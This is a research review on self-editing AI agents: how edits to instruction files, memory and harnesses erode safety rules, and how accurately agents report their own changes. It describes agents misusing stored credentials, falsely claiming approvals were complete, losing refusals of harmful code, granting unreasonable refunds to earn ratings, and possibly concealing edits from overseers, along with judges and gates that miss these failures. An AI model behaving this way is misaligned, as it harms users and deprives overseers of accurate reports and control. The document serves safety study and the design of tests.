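A safety rule can also survive word for word while other text undermines it. In one study, So and colleagues ran the optimiser GEPA three times on the AppWorld instructions, scoring only task success. All three final versions kept the credential rules unchanged and caused no harm under DeepSeek. But two of them had changed the template for the agent's notes, so that each stored password now came with an instruction to use it. One template told the agent to log in with "these exact credentials" whenever needed. Under Qwen3-30B, one of these two versions led to misuse in 2 of 40 runs, across two tasks, and the other in 5 of 40, across three tasks, compared with 0 of 80 for the original. These cases illustrate the risk but are too few to estimate its size.

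A model judge missed this change. It compared GEPA's edits with the original rules and flagged 17 of 45 rewrites of the credential rules as weakening a safeguard, but So and colleagues read the flagged rewrites and confirmed only 2. Thirteen of the other 15 had made the match check stricter by telling the agent to ignore noted passwords and use only those from the user's own list. The judge apparently counted the removal of the old check as a loss. It passed the new note template because every rule it was checking for was still there.

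The judge did better on the edits that DeepSeek wrote to cut costs. It would have blocked all 7 accepted edits that relaxed a check and passed the other 3. Those 7 edits weakened the rules themselves, which the judge had been told to look for. It is much less useful against changes to text that nobody has labelled as safety text.

Agents that edit their own AGENTS.md can create the same kind of conflict. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave a personal assistant access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. While it worked, the agent could revise its instruction files, its memory procedures or its tools, but only one of these in each trial. The requests at this stage called for ordinary things such as speed and completeness. Das and colleagues then switched off editing and gave new tasks to both the agent and a copy that had never edited itself.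 All of these tasks could be completed safely.

In one trial, the agent added the line "Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source" to AGENTS.md for cases where approval was needed. When the user later asked it to tell a contact that a vendor's record was still pending, the agent claimed in its draft that internal approvals were complete. Das and colleagues report that such failures often come from a specific new rule, worded with "always" or "default", that takes priority over the safety instructions at the top of the file.

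Agents that had edited their instruction files failed 93 of 240 safety tests and their unedited copies failed none, but a program had searched for tests that only the edited agent failed. Across all the versions of the tests that the search tried, for all three kinds of self-revision, edited agents failed 32.2% of the time and unedited ones 24.3%. This comparison is fairer, though it still comes from a search for failures. Some tests also encouraged unsafe actions. In one, the user explicitly asked the agent to send a friend complete insurance and bank details along with a note about dinner, so the edited file wasn't the only cause of the disclosure.

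### Memory can weaken refusals without any edit to a rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, but they studied a different kind of change. In their main memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. When they then asked it to write harmful code, adding those strategies to its context lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate of successful harmful requests from 0.6% to 20.6%.

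The agent did not delete or reword any safety rule in this experiment. Its refusals came from the model's training, and the added text was programming advice. The experiment compared the agent with one that had no strategies, so it can't separate the effect of what the agent learned from the effect of filling its context with coding advice. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still well below the original level.

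In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand in which an agent's memories recorded past actions and the ratings they had earned. Leading models of 2025 often repeated whatever had been rated highly, even when it harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models made these mistakes. Because the researchers chose the memories, the test shows that misleading experience can steer an agent, but not how often an agent would collect such experience.

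In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent gathered its own memories over 100 rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it collapsed because of a single memory rather than a long series of small changes. Some time in the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

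A third experiment changed the program around the model. An optimiser replaced a single answering step with three attempts and a step that combined them, and refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful. These results show that an agent can become less safe without any change to its safety instructions, but none of them measures whether a written rule survives self-editing.

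### Read-only text and rules that held

The simplest protection So and colleagues tried was making the safety text read-only. In four loops with DeepSeek as the editor, the program restored the credential rules and owner labels before testing each new version. The four final versions caused no harm when run with DeepSeek and led to harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. They also solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original and 60% for versions from the greedy gate. Four loops is a small sample, but there is no sign that the agent had to weaken its safeguards to improve.

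Read-only text has the same weakness as the judge, because somebody has to decide in advance which text matters. In one of the four loops, the agent added a tip outside the frozen text against "extra profile/account checks", which discourages a check that the frozen text requires.

In OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered task success by about 5 percentage points. The leave-one-out gate also kept all six protected, but it lowered task success by 35 points because it kept slow rules as backups. The gate checks whether rules are present and sufficient, but it still let the match check become weaker in all three loops where DeepSeek wrote the edits.

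*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes another approach, in which the prompts that generate new rules forbid any relaxation of the agent's policy. Two reviews then check each proposed rule. The system blocks the rule only if both report a violation, so a violation gets through if either review misses it. A ban on relaxing rules might also miss a change like GEPA's note template, which doesn't explicitly relax any rule.

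Safety rules can also survive when none of the text is frozen. In a version of OpsSim with exactly one rule against each danger, a large audit rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate would have accepted, and every rule survived in all six loops. The audit's 120 trap runs per version were enough to detect a deletion because no backup rule masked its effect. The batch veto, which used only about four traps at a time, still let five of six loops become unprotected. GEPA's edits to the credential rules made them stricter more often than looser, although none of those edits reached a final version.

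*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports that a set of core safety properties held through six further releases of an agent system, with the same checks repeated each time. The paper is the developers' account of their own system. A machine verified the core properties on a model of the system, which doesn't show whether a language model will obey a sentence in its prompt.

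The evidence for erosion also has limits. So and colleagues studied two constructed environments, each with one type of harm, and most of their loops forced a deletion in every round. They fixed 177 predictions in advance, of which 113 held and 49 failed. Of the 14 tests behind their main claims, 7 came out as predicted. The others didn't reverse any claim, but some effects were weaker or stronger than predicted, and two of the gates that check for harm protected less well.

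The researchers also looked for erosion in places where they found none. In a simulated shop, they deleted the rule that the agent must get confirmation before changing a customer's records, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The model already had the habit, so the written rule made no measurable difference and no gate could have detected the loss. The rule would matter only if the operator switched to a model without that habit.

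## Does the instruction file still describe how the agent behaves?

After So and colleagues deleted the confirmation rule in their simulated shop, the agent still asked before every change, though nothing in its instructions told it to. An agent's conduct can also change while its instruction file stays the same, because the file is only one of several things that affect how the agent behaves. Someone who reads the file carefully and describes the agent honestly can therefore still be wrong, and so can an agent describing itself.

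### What else shapes the agent

Some of the text that governs an agent isn't in any instruction file. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which a model condenses records of similar past runs into guidance for the current task. The program then appends this guidance to the system prompt under a heading such as "Avoidance Rules". An agent that quoted its entire instruction file would still omit these rules.

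Rules can also appear in several files at once, as Meta-Harness's rule against guessing did, and someone who checks only the prompt can't know whether the other files agree with it. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits to text files by three agents over 22 days and 335 sessions, and 71 writes to MEMORY.md. Much of what the agents wrote was essays, logs and task lists that may never have affected behaviour, but comparing two copies of SOUL.md would show none of it.

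Memory can greatly affect how an agent behaves even when its persona text is fixed. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself. In one simulation they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave copies of twenty ordinary agents either the authoritarian agent's memory or its persona, and scored the copies on 105 personality measures.

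Agents that kept their own persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory moved about 60% of the way towards its scores. Agents that received only its persona moved almost as far. The two effects overlap, so they don't sum to 100%. Alisch and colleagues also restarted the simulation after swapping two agents' memories and conversation histories. Each agent behaved as the other had, starting with its next turn.

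Comparing persona prompts would have shown no difference in the agents that received only a new memory. But the experiment is an extreme case. All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian donor and the same model, and receiving a donor's memories all at once is different from accumulating new ones over months. The experiment shows how strongly memory can influence an agent's behavior, but not how quickly ordinary notes would do so.

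### Total drift and observable drift

Krti Tallam's *Layered Mutability* offers a vocabulary for the gap between file and behaviour. It divides whatever shapes an agent into five layers.

| Layer | What belongs to it | How well a person can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | The model's basic abilities and tendencies | Only through behaviour |
| 2. Post-training alignment | Habits and refusals that the developer trained in afterwards | Only through behaviour |
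| 3. Self-narrative | Persona files and role prompts | Well: anyone can compare and restore versions |
| 4. Memory | Stored notes, and how the agent selects and retrieves them | Partly: the notes are readable, but their influence isn't |
| 5. Weight-level adaptation | Further training that the agent's own activity brings about | Hardly at all |

Let *z*ₜ⁽ˡ⁾ be the state of layer *l* at time *t*. The total drift between times *t*₀ and *t*₁ is

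*D* = Σ α₍ₗ₎ × *d*₍ₗ₎(*z*ₜ₀⁽ˡ⁾, *z*ₜ₁⁽ˡ⁾), summed over the five layers.

Here *d*₍ₗ₎ is a distance suited to the layer, and α₍ₗ₎ is a weight for how much the layer matters to safety. An overseer never has the agent's full state *x*ₜ, only some part or trace of it, *O*(*x*ₜ), such as certain files and logs. The drift that the overseer can observe is

*D*ₒᵦₛ = *d*ₒ(*O*(*x*ₜ₀), *O*(*x*ₜ₁)).

Tallam warns that *D* may grow much faster than observable drift, *D*ₒᵦₛ. If an overseer reads only SOUL.md and the agent writes fifty memory notes without touching that file, observable drift is zero, however much the notes have changed the agent. Observable drift rises if the overseer also reads the notes, but it is hard to tell from a note's wording how much it will affect a later decision.

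Nobody can calculate *D* for a real agent at present, since that would require a distance and a weight for every layer. Tallam also proposes a score for how hard each layer is to govern:

*g* = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05).

In this formula *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects behaviour, *r* how reversible it is and *o* how observable. The persona file scores 0.02 and memory 0.61. Tallam makes clear that these values are illustrative. Most of the gap comes from one assumption, *r* = 0.95, which makes a persona file almost fully reversible. With memory's *r* of 0.35, the persona file would score 0.31. An *r* of 0.95 is reasonable for the file's text, since restoring an old copy takes seconds, but it would take an experiment to find out whether that also restores the agent's earlier behaviour.

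### Restoring the file without restoring the behaviour

Tallam wrote two descriptions for an agent to load. The original called for careful, thorough answers that were open about uncertainty. The edited one called for concise, decisive answers with as few caveats as possible. The agent, running on gpt-4.1-mini, then faced five workplace problems:

- whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data
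- how to handle an odd payment just below the threshold for review
- what to tell a customer after a possible data leak
- whether to approve a contract with one vague clause
- whether to release a barely tested software fix

In two of the four conditions, the agent had memory notes that it had gathered under the edited description. While it gathered them, a user sent five messages asking for speed, such as "if there is uncertainty, compress it", and the agent decided which exchanges to store. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored every answer from 1 to 7. The "edited trait" in the table is the concise, decisive style requested in the edit.

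| Condition | Description loaded | Memory notes | Edited trait | Thoroughness | Agreement with the loaded description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Original | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

With the edit and the notes in place, the trait scored 7.0, which was 5.0 points above the control's 2.0. After the original description was restored, it still scored 5.4, or 3.4 points above the control. The share of the change that survived was 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68. Tallam calls this share the *hysteresis ratio*, after the term for an effect that outlasts its cause. A ratio of 0 would mean a full return to the starting point, and 1 would mean that restoring the file had no effect. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the agent's bias towards action, and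 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty.

The last column matters most to anyone who relies on the file. In the first three conditions, a reader could have predicted the sort of answers the agent gave from the description. In the fourth, agreement with the file dropped from 7.0 to 3.6, and a reader would have expected a careful adviser but found a rather hasty one.

If the user had asked this agent how its description differed from the version they approved, it could truthfully have answered that there was no difference. The user would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that the agent behaved as before. An accurate report on changes to the instruction text alone can mislead users in this way, even with no dishonesty involved, so the report would have to cover the memory notes too.

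The effect of the edit itself is less clear. One message asked the agent to remember that this team valued speed and momentum over completeness, so an agent that keeps giving short answers may simply be doing what its user wants. Tallam also did not test the same five messages under the original description. The agent might have stored much the same notes and become just as hasty without any edit. The result is therefore good evidence that memory can outweigh a persona file, but weak evidence that an edit has an effect of its own after it is reversed. It also rests on five problems and one small model, with a judge from the same company.

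### A second experiment with neutral notes

In the second experiment, Tallam dropped the judge and wrote the agent's memory beforehand, as a fixed set of 50 brief technical questions and answers unrelated to the problems. The descriptions were shorter than before but differed in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten questions about security operations three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 240 responses.

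A program converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the control answer to the same question. The ratio is now the distance in the restored condition divided by the distance in the condition with both the edit and the memory, averaged over each model's 30 answers.

| Model | Distance, edit only | Distance, edit and memory | Distance, restored | Average ratio (95% interval) |
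|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.784 (0.719 to 0.849) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.796 (0.744 to 0.854) |

Both ratios are far above the 0.30 threshold Tallam had set two days earlier, even with wider intervals to account for similarities between answers from the same run. A character-by-character comparison gave even higher ratios, 0.917 and 0.954, but it is very sensitive to length, and the edited description made the answers shorter.

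These figures do not confirm the first experiment because, as Tallam explains, no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. The restored agent had fifty items in its input that the control lacked, and almost any added text can change a model's answers. Either a lasting influence of the edit or a general effect of extra context would produce a high ratio.

The design gives the edit very little chance to have a lasting influence. The fifty items were the same whichever description the agent had loaded, and a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In the restored condition, the model received the original description and fifty unrelated items, so nothing in its input came from the edit. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 in the restored condition. The brevity of the items could well explain this difference, since Tallam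 suspects that they also encouraged short answers in the edited condition.

The measure is also weak because it captures only how far an answer is from the control, not in which direction, so two answers can be equally far from the control and quite unlike each other. GPT-4o-mini's restored answers were about as far from the control as its edited ones (0.149 and 0.153), but this doesn't show that the two sets were alike. The trait scores in the first experiment did have a direction, so it was the better test in that respect.

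Tallam planned a follow-up with 2,700 responses but does not appear to have published any results from it. It would add two conditions, one with the description restored and the memory cleared, and one with meaningless filler of the same length as the notes. The second is likely to be more informative. The first gives the model exactly the same input as the control, as Tallam acknowledges, so the answers should match apart from random variation. If filler changed the answers as much as the notes did, the content of the notes would hardly matter. To isolate the effects that remain after an edit is undone, a study would also have to let agents write their own notes under each description, and then test all the agents under the original description.

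Firmer evidence shows that old text still influences an agent that has been told to disregard it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports tests in which a user pressed a model to accept a wrong answer, then asked it to ignore the pressure and answer factually. The request often weakened the wrong answer's influence without removing it, and how much remained varied between models and sets of questions. The earlier conversation was still in the context window throughout. An agent that adds "ignore the earlier preference for speed" to its instructions while the old notes keep loading is in a similar position, so deleting the notes is probably safer than telling the agent to ignore them.

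### When training holds behaviour steady

A file can also change more than the agent does. Tallam accepts that post-training often outweighs edits to a persona file today, and gives this as the reason plain text instructions seldom override trained safety habits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which language models work by adopting roles, and post-training gives the helpful assistant a privileged place among them. If that is right, an agent could rewrite its entire persona file, report that it has changed, and still fall back on the assistant role most of the time.

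*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence by comparing characters that share a model, tools and context, and differ only in their persona specification. Two of them gave nearly the same advice about feedback. Both separated it from validation, recommended starting with strengths, and added in almost identical words that honesty need not be brutal. On factual questions, the persona affected how complete an answer was but not whether it was correct. The paper also cites earlier work in which models drifted back towards their default assistant persona over long interactions. A persona file can therefore become a less accurate description of the agent during one conversation, even if the file doesn't change.

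Other evidence suggests that the file matters much more. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* varied three things in its OpenClaw agents, and SOUL.md made the biggest difference to how they wrote. On the same model, one agent averaged 9 words per message with a file that told it to speak rarely, while another averaged 261 with the persona of an explainer. The message that woke these agents told them to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which must have strengthened the effect. The study also measured style, such as length, questions and words of disagreement, rather than substance. Perhaps persona files mostly determine style and training mostly determines substance. This would fit both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

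Any steadiness that comes from training lasts only while the operator keeps the same model. The same researchers ran the stock SOUL.md on four other models. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words per message, and GPT 5.4 averaged only 96. GPT 5.4 asked no questions and posted in a single community, while Qwen 3.6 Plus posted in six. The researchers observed one agent per model for one week, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with lasting memory, reports from its own tests that Opus models are less likely than GPT 5.4 or GPT 5.5 to clear their memory when someone pushes them to. Each time MJ Rathbun's operator switched models, the agent's behavior could have changed without any change to its soul file.

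## What would an accurate account of accumulated edits contain?

A change report can cover which words changed, how the agent's behaviour changed, and whether the change matters to the person responsible for the agent. An agent can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, a report on the restored persona file in *Layered Mutability* could describe the agent's instructions accurately and still mislead the user about its behaviour.

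### Right about the words, wrong about the rest

In an invented example, a charity uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent's baseline instructions include the rule "Ask the treasurer before spending more than £50." Over four months the agent makes 30 self-edits, six of them to this rule, and then sends the treasurer a change report that quotes the old rule and the new one: "Ask the treasurer before buying any item over £80, excluding tax and delivery, unless it is a repeat purchase or comes from a regular supplier." The agent adds that this raises the limit by £30, in line with prices, and that nothing needs her attention.

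Both quotations are exact, but the agent is wrong about its behaviour. It would now buy ten chairs at £75 each from an unfamiliar shop, or a £3,000 photocopier from a regular supplier, without asking. It is also wrong about what needs her attention, since she would have restored the old rule if she had understood this. A report saying "I now make most purchases without asking you" would have been far more useful, even without any quotations.

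Accountants have a test for the third claim. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), guidance from staff of the US securities regulator on measuring errors in company accounts, cites the standard definition of a *material* item. An item is material if including or correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. The photocopier passes easily. But the answer depends on the reader, and the treasurer of a large company might not care about £3,000. A model can make a reasonable guess about what matters to a person from what they have objected to before, so Keep a Changelog (2026), a guide to recording changes in software, seems to go too far in saying that a model can't decide what is notable for a project's readers. It would still be safer for the treasurer to list in advance the rules she always wants to hear about.

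### What the agent has to go on

How much an agent can know about its own changes depends on what somebody has kept.

| What the agent has | Which words changed | How its behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| The current file only | It can only guess | It can only guess |
| Its own log of reasons | It knows roughly what it meant to change | It knows what it expected to happen |
| Every past version | It can find out exactly | It can predict from the text |
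| Past versions and records of behaviour | It can find out exactly | It can check its predictions against situations that came up |

An agent that has only the current file should say it can't tell which instructions were added later. The exemption for regular suppliers may look like a later addition, but nothing in the sentence shows when it was written.

A log of reasons is useful only if its entries are informative. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) collected 204 notes that software developers had attached to changes in their prompts, and had to set aside a category of general notes that gave little information about why the prompt was changed. Even a careful log omits changes that its author didn't intend, such as turning £50 into £500 while tidying a list. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited documents repeatedly. Deletion explained only 22–27% of the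 damage done by Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the main problem was incorrectly altered content.

If every past version is saved, an ordinary comparison program can list each added and deleted line. A model that reads the two versions itself is much less reliable, particularly about deletions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. It scored the answers with F1, which rewards finding the missing lines and penalises naming lines that are still there. On code changes from GitHub, the best model scored 40.0%. Three of the models also looked for inserted lines in the same kind of text, and all scored at least 86.2%.

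Newer models may well do better, but the tested models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and losing a single rule from a long instruction file is an extreme case of that. They did much better when a marker showed where each gap was, so an agent writing a change report should get the output of a comparison program instead of two files to read side by side.

Records of behaviour add evidence about the effects of edits, but only for situations that came up. If the agent consulted the treasurer on 40 orders in January and 10 in May, the orders may have been smaller in May. If nobody needed a photocopier, the records contain nothing about how the agent would buy one.

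### Why thirty reasons don't add up to a direction

An agent with a complete log could copy out all thirty local rationales and call the result a change report. These are the six for the spending rule:

| Edit | Change to the rule | Local rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The limit rises from £50 to £60. | Prices have gone up since the treasurer wrote the rule. |
| 9 | Tax and delivery do not count. | The rule did not specify whether they count. |
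| 13 | The limit applies to each item. | The rule could mean an item or a whole order. |
| 18 | Repeat purchases need no approval. | The treasurer approved the same box of paper three times. |
| 22 | The limit rises from £60 to £80. | A £68 toner cartridge held up a mailing. |
| 27 | Regular suppliers need no approval. | The treasurer has never refused an order from one. |

The reasons in the right-hand column for edits 9 and 13 don't show which way the rule changed. "The rule did not specify whether they count" would explain including tax and delivery just as well as excluding them, but including them would have made the agent ask more often. Recording the old and new wording beside each reason would solve this, but the log would then amount to a set of past versions.

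Knowing the direction of every edit isn't enough to work out the size of their combined effect. The agent can order the ten chairs at £75 each without asking only because edit 22 raised the limit from £60 to £80 and another edit applied the limit to each item instead of the whole order. With only one of these edits, the agent would still have to ask, because £750 is over an £80 order limit and £75 is over a £60 item limit. The agent didn't mention either edit in its rationale for the other.

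Each rationale also compares the rule with the version just before it. The SEC staff describe the same mistake in accounting. A company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years, judging each year that $20 is too small to matter. By the fifth year the balance sheet is wrong by $100. The staff require companies to measure the error as both $20 and $100, and to correct the accounts if either is material.

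The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, takes a similar approach to software changes. In its guidance, it asks manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, and to compare each modified device with the version it last cleared. Changes that individually need no new clearance can together require one. The manufacturer's submission should then also describe the smaller changes made since the last clearance. For an agent, the baseline version corresponds to the cleared device.

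Comparing only the first and last versions can also miss changes that mattered. If the agent deletes the spending rule in March and restores it in April, the two versions match, yet the agent may have spent thousands of pounds in between. The SEC staff make a related point about accounting errors, which is that the method that looks only at the closing balance ignores the effect of reversing an earlier error. A full account therefore needs the net change since the baseline and any temporary change that had an effect while it lasted.

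### Can an edit change how the agent reports it?

There is also an argument that self-editing can distort the agent's judgement of what to report:

1. The agent writes its change report under its current instructions.
2. Those instructions influence what it treats as worth mentioning.
3. An edit can therefore change the standard by which the agent reports that edit.

Suppose the charity's agent has a rule to leave routine purchases out of its reports, and edit 27 classifies everything from regular suppliers as routine. That edit would then both let the agent buy the photocopier without asking and keep the purchase out of the report.

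The first premise is normally true because programs such as OpenClaw load the instruction files for every run, but people can change that setup. The treasurer could have the report written in a session that loads the baseline version, or by a different model that never receives the agent's instructions.

Evidence for the second premise is indirect. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) compared system prompts that spelled out that an agent must use its whole budget, including stocks it already held, with vaguer prompts that didn't. GPT-5-Mini struggled to stick to its goal under the vaguer prompt but stuck to it consistently under the explicit one. Most other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse with the explicit wording. This experiment tested goal pursuit, not reporting. The first experiment in *Layered Mutability* is somewhat more relevant. A description that asked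 for few caveats made the agent's advice less thorough, and a change report written under that description would plausibly contain fewer warnings. Nobody appears to have tested this on change reports.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only that an edit can change the reporting standard. Most edits, such as a new supplier's address, presumably don't.

Psychologists call a similar problem in people *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, although they said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that the course had changed the participants' standard for dogmatism. Such shifts may be common. *Response shifting*, a review of qualitative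 research, cites Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues' study of cancer patients, in which the patients' reference group changed in 152 of 342 comparisons between earlier and later answers.

Howard and colleagues' remedy was to ask people after the course to rate how dogmatic they had been before it, so that both ratings used the new standard. This relies on memory, and people may reconstruct their past from how much they believe they should have changed. An agent allows a better comparison because, unlike a person, it can be returned to its old standard if somebody kept the baseline instructions. The same model can then write one report under the current instructions and another under the old ones, using identical records. Any consistent difference between the reports comes from the instructions.

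The main objection is that an agent's judgement also comes from training, which its edits to files such as SOUL.md don't change. Anthropic, for example, says that *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, plays a crucial role in training them. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for the objection. Thirteen models summarised technical documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words, and the researchers tracked which information survived as the summaries got shorter. Each model made much the same choices on repeated runs, and different models broadly agreed. This suggests that models learn a fairly stable standard in training, but the experiment didn't test how well the standard holds when standing instructions change. The models' choices also matched expert ratings of importance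 only weakly, so a stable standard may still be the wrong one for the reader.

The second part of the objection is that written changes, unlike changes in weights, can be compared exactly. This is a strong reply about the wording, because a comparison program has no standard that an edit could shift. But the program only lists the changes, and somebody still has to decide which of the thirty edits to put first and what they amount to. If the agent decides, it uses a standard that the edits may have shifted. Training probably limits how far that standard can shift, though nobody knows by how much.

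### Four reasons for leaving a change out

An important omission from a change report has at least four possible causes, and the omission alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Each cause should respond to a different intervention.

| Cause | What has gone wrong | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing history | The agent has no record of the earlier wording | The change appears in the report once the agent has the old versions |
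| Poor summarising | The agent has the record but overlooks the change or drops it | The omission persists under the baseline instructions, but the agent finds the change when it checks each edit in turn |
| Altered standards | The current instructions make the change seem unimportant | The change appears when the same model reports from the same records under the baseline instructions |
| Deliberate concealment | The agent withholds a change that it recognises as important | The agent reports the change to a reader who can't reverse it and omits it for one who can |

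An agent can gradually lose its edit history even if nobody deletes a file. If it keeps a running summary of its changes, repeated condensing may remove the early ones. Lam and colleagues regard repeated condensing as the main source of drift in stored memory.

These comparisons can mislead. If an edit told the agent to keep reports under 100 words, restoring the baseline instructions would bring back the missing changes by allowing more space, so both reports need the same length limit. Concealment is the hardest cause to establish. An agent might have an innocent reason to tell more to a reader with no power over it, such as assuming that this reader wants background. The two readers should therefore have the same stated interest in the agent and differ only in whether they can undo its edits. A reasoning record in which the model plans to hide a change would be stronger evidence, though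 the absence of such a record proves little.

Asking the agent why it left out a change is unlikely to reveal the reason. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience* also had models rate each topic's importance directly, and the ratings did not reliably match what the models put in their summaries. An agent can therefore omit a change from its report without trying to hide it, then call the change important when asked.

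### A test with a known answer

A researcher could measure the accuracy of change reports by planting a series of edits whose combined effect is known. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) is the closest precedent. Its simulated users revise a request through a planned series of changes, so the correct final request is known. Agents did much worse on these conversations than on control conversations with the same number of turns, so length alone wasn't the problem. The benchmark tests whether an agent acts on the final request, while a test of change reports would also ask the agent to describe the changes.

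For the charity's agent, the researcher prepares 30 edits, each with a plausible local rationale. Six loosen the spending rule, four tighten a different rule on sharing staff addresses, and the other 20 concern matters such as file names and tone. The researcher includes the four tightening edits so that an agent could describe itself as more careful without inventing anything.

The researcher then measures the combined effect with 40 behavioural probes, each a purchase the agent might have to make. Suppose the agent asks the treasurer in 32 of them (80%) under the baseline version and in 8 (20%) under the final one. Inferring the effect from the text alone would be unwise, because the old limit may survive in another file. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, met this problem when they tried to delete single facts from doctors' notes. They could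 verify only 71 of 126 complete deletions, mostly because the fact was still present elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Next, the researcher asks the agent how its instructions have changed since the baseline and what difference this makes. Only after the agent has answered does the researcher ask it to estimate how often it would have consulted the treasurer before and how often it would now, since that question gives away the subject. Three invented reports show why the scores need to stay separate:

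| Score | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening edits omitted | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| False claims about edits | 1 of 19 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| Stated direction | More careful | None | Asks much less |
| Estimated change in asking | 80% to 85% | No estimate | 75% to 25% |
| Estimated change ÷ actual change | 5 / −60 = −0.08 | None | −50 / −60 = 0.83 |

The last row is 1 for a perfect estimate, a smaller positive number for an understatement, and negative for an estimate in the wrong direction. The distance between embeddings, which Lam and colleagues use to define drift in memory, would not work here because it has no direction.

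Report A invents a monthly spending cap and gets the direction of the changes wrong. Report B accurately lists all thirty edits with a sensible reason for each, but the treasurer would not learn from it that the agent has largely stopped asking her. Report C mentions only the exemption for regular suppliers, but it gives her the information she most needs. Ranking the reports by average score could easily put B first.

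Some omissions will be due to chance. If an agent mentioned 10 of the 30 edits at random, it would include two of the six on average, and the probability of missing all six would be

C(20, 6) / C(30, 6) = 38,760 / 593,775 ≈ 6.5%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Two independent reports would both miss all six only about 0.4% of the time. The researcher should also run a mirror series in which six edits of similar length, in the same positions, tighten the spending rule. Careless summarising should lose about as many edits in either series. If the agent reports the tightening and leaves out the loosening, the researcher can rerun the test under the baseline instructions, and then with readers who can or can't reverse the edits. The total should stay at 30 throughout. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, the harder cases had more withdrawn requirements and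 were also longer, so the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

Scoring thousands of reports would probably require a model as judge, and how the researcher poses the question to it matters a great deal. Fox and colleagues tested judges on pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a planted error. Eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at ranking the flawed note lower when the error was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission (0.5 is chance). Judges did better when they first listed the facts and then checked whether each one was present, but the two best methods still caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. The judge's task would be easier in this test because the researcher already has the list of 30 edits, though a person should still check the six that matter.

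The test can be valid even though the agent didn't make the edits itself, because an agent that reports on its own edits months later also has to work from records. If the planted records look like the ones the agent normally keeps, the task is nearly the same. The researcher can make them more realistic by having the same model write the edits in earlier sessions, in response to staged complaints about the spending rule.

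## How accurate are agents' accounts of their own changes?

Nobody appears to have checked an agent's summary of its self-edits against the version history. The closest published evidence comes from coding agents, which describe their changes to software in public, where researchers can compare the descriptions with the code.

### Coding agents describing their own changes

Changes to a shared software project usually come with two kinds of description. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and its short message is a little like a local rationale. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project, and its longer description for reviewers is a little like a change report.

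Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that did not match the code. They took 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and gave each a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 0.3 × *s*(scope) + 0.4 × *s*(files) + 0.3 × *s*(task).

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The files part measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests. The task part measures whether the wording suits the type of job. Gong and colleagues treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 requests (1.7%) fell below it.
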